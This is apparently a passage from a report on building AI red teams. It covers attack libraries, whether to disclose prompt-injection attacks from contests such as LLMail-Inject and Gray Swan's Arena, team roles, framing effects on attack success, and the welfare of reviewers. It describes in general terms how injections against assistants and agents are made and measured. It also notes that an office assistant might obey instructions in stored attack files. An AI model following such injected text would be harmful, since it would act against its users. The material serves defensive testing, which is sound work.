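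Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. New scenarios matter as much as new models, because contestants can reuse what worked before if a scenario is repeated. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform and opened IPI Black, the competition on indirect injection that Reflection and others sponsor. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prize money of $300,000 and says new scenarios would appear every week until 2 November. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, where vetted participants sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so their attacks are more likely to remain usable as a holdout.

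A red team that takes attacks from a competition still has to filter, adapt and retest them. In two public contests in Damianakis and Psounis's corpus, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. The successful ones fit the contest's scenarios, such as a shop's review page, and may need a new payload and position before they suit a company's mailbox. The Arena's organisers also tested each attack only once per model, so the red team has to measure how reliably it works.

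### Who may read the attacks

A library of working attacks would be valuable to a thief, so access should depend on what each person does. The tester who maintains an entry needs to read the attack text, but a developer who reruns the tests needs only the results, because the harness can fetch the text without displaying it. Attacks on unrepaired flaws need the tightest restrictions, and an entry can become less sensitive after the repair.

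The attacks in the library can also affect the company's own AI tools. If the office assistant searches the folder where the files are stored, an employee's question may retrieve one of them, and the assistant may follow the instructions inside. A coding agent that helps maintain the library runs the same risk. The team should keep the texts where no company agent can read them, or encrypt them until the harness needs them.

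Sharing attacks outside the company is more controversial. Microsoft and its partners ran the LLMail-Inject contest, in which people wrote injections against specific defences, and *LLMail-Inject* (2025) links to the public dataset. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists the aims as improving defences and raising awareness of the techniques, and describes the data as useful to others as well as to Microsoft. Researchers can use the attack texts to check published claims, and a small company can use them to test its product without paying for a contest. Damianakis and Psounis could build their corpus only because others had published attacks.

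The Arena's organisers were more cautious and gave different groups different parts of the data:

| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| The public | The test software without the attacks, plus 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models |
| AI developers who took part | All attack data on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British and American government institutes | All the competition data |
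| Others who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

The last arrangement lets an outsider get a score without reading the attacks, and it keeps the attacks out of public training data. But the outsider has to trust the organisers' account of what they ran, and a developer can't tell from a score alone what to repair.

The 95 public attacks are the least dangerous to closed models, which also makes them the least useful for testing a strong one. Selecting attacks this way does less to protect people who use Qwen, because anyone can download an open-weight model and nobody can update all the copies already in use. But attackers probably gained little, because Qwen was already the easiest target in the reruns.

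For ordinary software flaws, the usual compromise is to tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix. That works for flaws in the software around a model, such as an image URL that sends data out. It works less well for the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, which may never be completely fixed. Waiting for a complete fix could therefore keep an attack secret permanently, while publishing immediately would give attackers a text that still works. The Arena's simulation template is easy to adapt, which is a good reason to be cautious about publishing.

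Publishing the technique but withholding the attack's text is often a reasonable compromise. Dziemian and colleagues do this with their five groups of near-identical attacks, which they describe only in general terms. Defenders can then write new attacks using the same technique, and these make better tests than copied ones. Skilled attackers can do the same, so withholding the text mainly stops people who would only have copied it. Researchers verifying a reported success rate still need the exact attacks, which they could get under an agreement that limits who sees them. There is little reason to withhold old attacks that fail on every model still in wide use, and publishing them would give other teams regression tests they would otherwise have to write.

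## Who belongs on the team and how they are trained

An attack library lets one tester repeat another's work, but people still have to choose which harms to test for, build the test environment and notice when a judge has graded an answer wrongly. Hardly anyone does all of this well. The table lists the roles a red team needs, each with a task an employer could set a candidate, because someone who knows the vocabulary may still be unable to do the work.

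| Role | Must be able to | A task that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | Turn a vague worry into an attacker, a route and a harm | Interview a product's owner for an hour, write three threat models and defend the order in which to test them |
| Prompt specialist | Work out why an attack failed and change it accordingly | Read the logs of ten failed injections, explain each failure and get one to work within 20 more tries |
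| Application-security tester | Find flaws in the permissions, code and network around a model | Find a planted permission flaw in a small agent, using two accounts and no injections |
| Machine-learning engineer | Judge what a model or filter has learned | Take a filter that blocks 99% of known injections and design a test of whether it has memorised them |
| Harness engineer | Build isolated, repeatable tests with complete logs | Connect a harness to an unfamiliar agent, then show that it detects a planted failure and lets no traffic out |
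| Measurement specialist | Define success, check judges and state uncertainty | Take a log with 12 flagged successes in 300 tries, find the false ones and report a rate with its margin of error |
| Subject expert | Tell whether an answer would cause real harm | Rank 20 answers in their field by danger and explain what a layperson would get wrong |
| Language expert | Write and judge attacks in a language as its speakers use it | Find the translated attacks whose meaning has changed, and the answers that sound like refusals but comply |

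### Which roles one person can combine

One person can fill two roles well when both need the same knowledge. A threat modeller has already defined the harm precisely, so if she knows some statistics, she can also measure how often it occurs. A security tester who writes software can usually build the harness, because isolating an agent takes much the same knowledge of networks and permissions as breaking out of isolation. Someone else should then try to break out of it.

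The prompt specialist shouldn't make the final decision on whether her own attacks worked. After several days on one attack, she may be inclined to count a half-refusal as a success. A colleague can guard against this with little effort by labelling a random sample of her results without seeing her verdicts.

Subject knowledge is the hardest to learn on the job. A nurse can probably learn enough about prompts in a week to help test a medical chatbot, but learning nursing takes much longer.

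### Three people and a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that looks up orders, answers customers in English and Polish, and gives refunds of up to £50. The agent runs on another company's model. The shop hires three people for four weeks: a threat modeller who also measures the results, a prompt specialist, and a security tester who also builds the harness. The team doesn't need a machine-learning engineer because the shop trained neither the model nor a filter. A refunds clerk and a Polish-speaking colleague join the team for two days each.

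The clerk explains that dishonest customers rarely ask for one large refund and instead report the same parcel missing repeatedly, each time to a different member of staff. The security tester therefore checks how the software applies the £50 limit and finds that it limits each request, not each order, so ten claims for the same £45 order pay out £450. Finding this took no injection, and neither specialist would necessarily have thought to try it. The Polish speaker notices that the Polish answer promises the money, while the English one says a colleague will look into the claim. A customer might rely on that promise, as one relied on what Air Canada's chatbot said.

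The team can't test everything in four weeks. Nobody on it can look for a backdoor in the model, and nobody tried customer messages in other languages, so the team should list both as untested.

### A model developer's standing team

A company that releases several models a year can't know what its customers will build with them. It also tests continuously, so it needs at least one full-time person in each technical role, and several harness engineers if its agents run code for days. The measurement specialist should report to a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date, because a small change in the definition of success can make a bad result look acceptable. The company can employ experts in the subjects with the most serious risks, such as chemistry, and keep a list of outside experts for less common subjects and languages.

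Microsoft has organised part of its red team by harm. One of its adverts, copied on a job board, sought a technical lead for dangers such as loss of control of AI systems and help with chemistry or biology. The lead would set a strategy across these harms and coach the people in charge of each. Dividing a team this way can leave some attacks untested. If a poisoned web page makes a health chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, the security group may treat the dose as a medical matter, and the medical group may never test web pages. The lead should therefore plan some tests that no single group owns.

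### How companies and the NICE framework describe the work

In another advert, Microsoft describes its team as a mix of red teamers, researchers who attack machine-learning models, specialists in safety and responsible AI, and software developers. NVIDIA assigns each phase of an assessment to the people best equipped for it. Conventional security testers look for technical flaws, machine-learning researchers test the model, and responsible-AI staff deal with harm and abuse. Because NVIDIA pools these people, its security testers now contribute to academic papers and its data scientists get credit for finding software flaws.

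In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 talk, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at Google and DeepMind said that a team needs people with an attacker's mindset and machine-learning expertise. They thought a conventional red team might be enough for machine-learning APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a model. For products with a model built in, they wanted conventional red teaming, machine-learning red teaming and narrower tests of the model's answers. The shop's agent counts as a product with a model built in, although the shop reaches its model through an API.

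These accounts support most of the table. None of them lists a separate measurement specialist, but measurement skills do appear. Brunner and colleagues include collecting data on how well defences work among a red team's jobs. In its advert for a research role, *AI Security Researcher II*, Microsoft asks for someone who can frame open questions and design rigorous experiments. Its requirements for testers lean towards security, and the *Security Researcher* advert lists experience in cybersecurity and in testing agents. The adverts are undated copies from a single employer, so they are weak evidence about the wider job market.

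Employers who want a standard job description may turn to the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work. It contains work roles, which list the tasks of a job, and competency areas, which list only knowledge and skills. Prebil (2024), a workforce analyst, describes competency areas as focused on the learner. AI security is a competency area, for which NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

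The same release changed the area's description from securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and countering malicious use, which is the version CISA reproduces, to understanding AI systems and using them securely. That is even further from attacking them. NIST has said that AI may require new or updated work roles, but *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) adds only one, for managing supply chain risks. Employers can use the framework as a checklist of what a red teamer should know, but they will have to write their own list of tasks.

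### Is it security engineering or knowledge of people?

Some practitioners treat red teaming as a branch of security engineering. Their best argument is that security methods produce findings that others can reproduce and fix. The missing access controls and open network connections that NVIDIA kept finding are the same in every language, and an engineer can fix them regardless of the model's output. These practitioners agree that offensive or biased answers matter, but think other staff can test for them. Brunner and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they use "adversarial testing" for prompting a model for toxic or biased output and reserve "red teaming" for simulating a particular attacker from beginning to end.

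Others say that the work needs social, linguistic and professional knowledge because harm depends on who receives an answer and where. Majumdar and colleagues want policy experts to look for conflicts with regulations, ethicists to look for conflicts of values and domain specialists to assess real-world effects. They cite research that found that most company employees who red-team know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

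Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 suitable people from public datasets and papers, invited 76 and interviewed the 22 who accepted. All 22 had a background in computer science, and only three worked in industry. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, but several ran into questions they couldn't answer by searching. One had asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would harm his eyes. The English answer was a warning about ruined eyesight with a sarcastic remark, while the Chinese answer was not to worry. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A third said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from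 outside computer science.

Companies such as Microsoft employ these experts, but the interviews don't show that a mixed team finds more problems, because nobody compared one with a team of security engineers on the same system.

The team can resolve much of the disagreement by asking who could tell whether a given attack had worked. Anyone can see that a price list has arrived on an outside server, so the security engineers are right about that attack. But only a clinician can tell whether a chatbot's advice would endanger a diabetic, so a team without one can't count its successful attacks. The payments fraud from the beginning of the report falls in between, because a security tester can run the attack but someone who pays invoices is more likely to think of it.

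Subject experts can also be wrong about users. One company had psychologists help with an AI therapy product. Its developers found that standard questionnaires, which work well when a therapist gives them, left people confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them. A few sessions with real users would have been a better test than consulting a second psychologist.

### Pressure inside the organisation

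The therapy example comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025). The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work for technology companies, universities or government projects. Two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal recommendations, so the interviews show what can happen in an organisation but not how often it does.

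Eleven people described testing that began only after developers had built the product, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding that late delays the release. One team attacked the AI in a weather-forecasting product. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports that resulted and considered using them for publicity. When the team also got into the system behind the forecasts and paused its sensors, the defenders had no way to repair the flaw, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Some red teams were under more pressure because they were small and junior. One government project put six junior testers up against seventeen senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns.

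Some organisations did red teaming only to satisfy a regulator. An outside expert on one government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A system that passes that test can still give dangerous advice without using any of the keywords. A tester at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the worst.

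Better skills wouldn't have helped these teams much. Before the first test, the owner and the red team should agree who may stop it and on what grounds. A manager senior to the product's own manager should receive the findings. Someone from the red team should also review the design before anyone builds the product, when a change takes only a conversation and doesn't delay the launch.

### What the instructions change

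Even an independent team with the right people will look mainly for the problems its instructions describe. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 using people as attackers and 190 using programs. The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including their length, the harm they named, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some attackers received little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others received several hundred words of rules and strategies.

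To measure the effect, the researchers took five instructions from real exercises with people. A model rewrote each one for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions. A model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them by one fixed method and used them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results:

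| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for each level of detail hide the fact that narrow instructions worked best for psychological harm and worst for the other two areas. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with either of the more detailed versions, probably because naming a grave danger made the model refuse. A team that asked only about the poison would have reported that the model was well defended and missed anything found with the broader instructions.

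The results for examples and definitions are less certain. There were only five original instructions, and each either had them or didn't, so something else in the texts could explain the difference. All four properties together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. One model judged every answer. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean the attacks uncovered more kinds of harm. The main patterns did recur when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

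No people took part as attackers, and people may react differently. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners use a tool in which they described a character and a model rewrote attacks to suit it. The practitioners were more reluctant to make the content worse when they wrote as "I" than when they described somebody else. Many also explored directions they wouldn't have thought of on their own. A character is only what its author imagines, so a team can use one to vary its attacks but not to learn what real members of a group would find harmful.

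A red team can deal with framing with fairly little effort. It can begin with a session under broad instructions, before the testers have seen any threat models, and then give each tester a specific threat model. It should store the instructions with the results, because "no psychological harm found" means little if nobody asked the testers to look for it.

### Inside and outside testers

Internal testers know the system, can read its logs and can start before it is finished, but that knowledge can narrow their ideas. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines. Outsiders have different habits and often rarer knowledge. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft announces gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages,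 regions and kinds of attack. The company says no single internal team can fully supply this expertise.

An outside tester isn't necessarily independent. Both of the men who told Ren and colleagues that managers wanted the defenders to win were outsourced testers. A contractor who hopes for more work has reason to be gentle, possibly more reason than an employee with a secure job. Microsoft's gifts to the laboratories are unrestricted, so the company doesn't direct their research, though a laboratory may still hope for another gift. An owner who wants an independent result should fix the fee and scope in advance, let the testers report what they could not test, and agree on what they may publish.

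Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory from its models because his safety research involved harmful content. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no answer and left those models out. For most products, it is sensible to have an internal team test every release and outsiders test the major ones. The outsiders should work for the first few days without seeing the internal findings, or they will tend to repeat them.

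### Practice, competitions and certificates

A practice range is a deliberately vulnerable system that people may attack freely. Gandalf, the password game on which Microsoft tried PyRIT, is a simple one, and AgentDojo can serve as a range for agents. A team can also build its own from a copy of a product. Suppose a coach plants ten flaws in a copy of the office assistant and a new tester finds six. If the four she misses all concern permissions, the coach knows what to teach next. He couldn't learn this from a test of the real product, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. He should also give her one system with no planted flaws, to see whether she reports problems that aren't there.

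Competitions give contestants unfamiliar targets and let them compare their results with other people's. They have also brought people into the field. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees began with a red-team contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and Gray Swan hired a top contestant from its own competitions. But the organisers usually choose the target, the entry point and the harm, so contestants get little practice in threat modelling or in persuading a system's owner to fix a problem.

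To teach those skills, NVIDIA suggests tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an invented incident. In one, a storage folder holding a company's production models has been open to the public, and a stranger has changed some files. The team works out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would have noticed. A security tester will probably ask about access and a data scientist about the models' behaviour, so each learns what the other looks for.

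A certificate's value depends on how its holder earned it. CISA lists a self-paced online course whose aims include understanding principles, analysing threats and exploring techniques. The aims of another course it lists include conducting red-team exercises, and the training company SANS offers *SEC536*, on penetration testing of AI systems. Someone who has completed such a course has probably met the main terms and attacks. An employer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the holder could find a flaw in an unfamiliar agent, explain it to the owner and admit what remained untested. It helps to ask whether the exam used an unfamiliar target, whether a person marked the report and how many candidates failed. If the answers are vague, the employer will learn more by having the holder spend an afternoon on one of the tasks in the table above.

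### Care for people who see disturbing material

Some red teamers spend their days reading about abuse or labelling violent and pornographic images. Most companies covered by Ren and colleagues' interviews offered them no formal psychological support, and coworkers looked after one another or kept quiet. At one company, men who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers thought women were less likely to quit and gradually gave them all of the work with pornography.

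Automation reduces how much of such material people write, but not necessarily how much they read. Feffer and colleagues used programs to write all the attacks, but the researchers who checked the answers still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. A plan for an automated test should therefore include the reviewers' hours and support for them.

Managers should describe the material before anyone accepts the work, let people refuse or stop without harm to their careers, and never assign the work by sex. They can limit the hours, rotate the work among volunteers, pay for a counsellor who doesn't report to them, and show images small, blurred and without colour until a reviewer needs the detail. Reviewers can often review fewer images. If a test produces 600 disturbing images and the team only needs to know what share of them break a rule, the team can estimate that share to within about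 nine percentage points from a random sample of 100.
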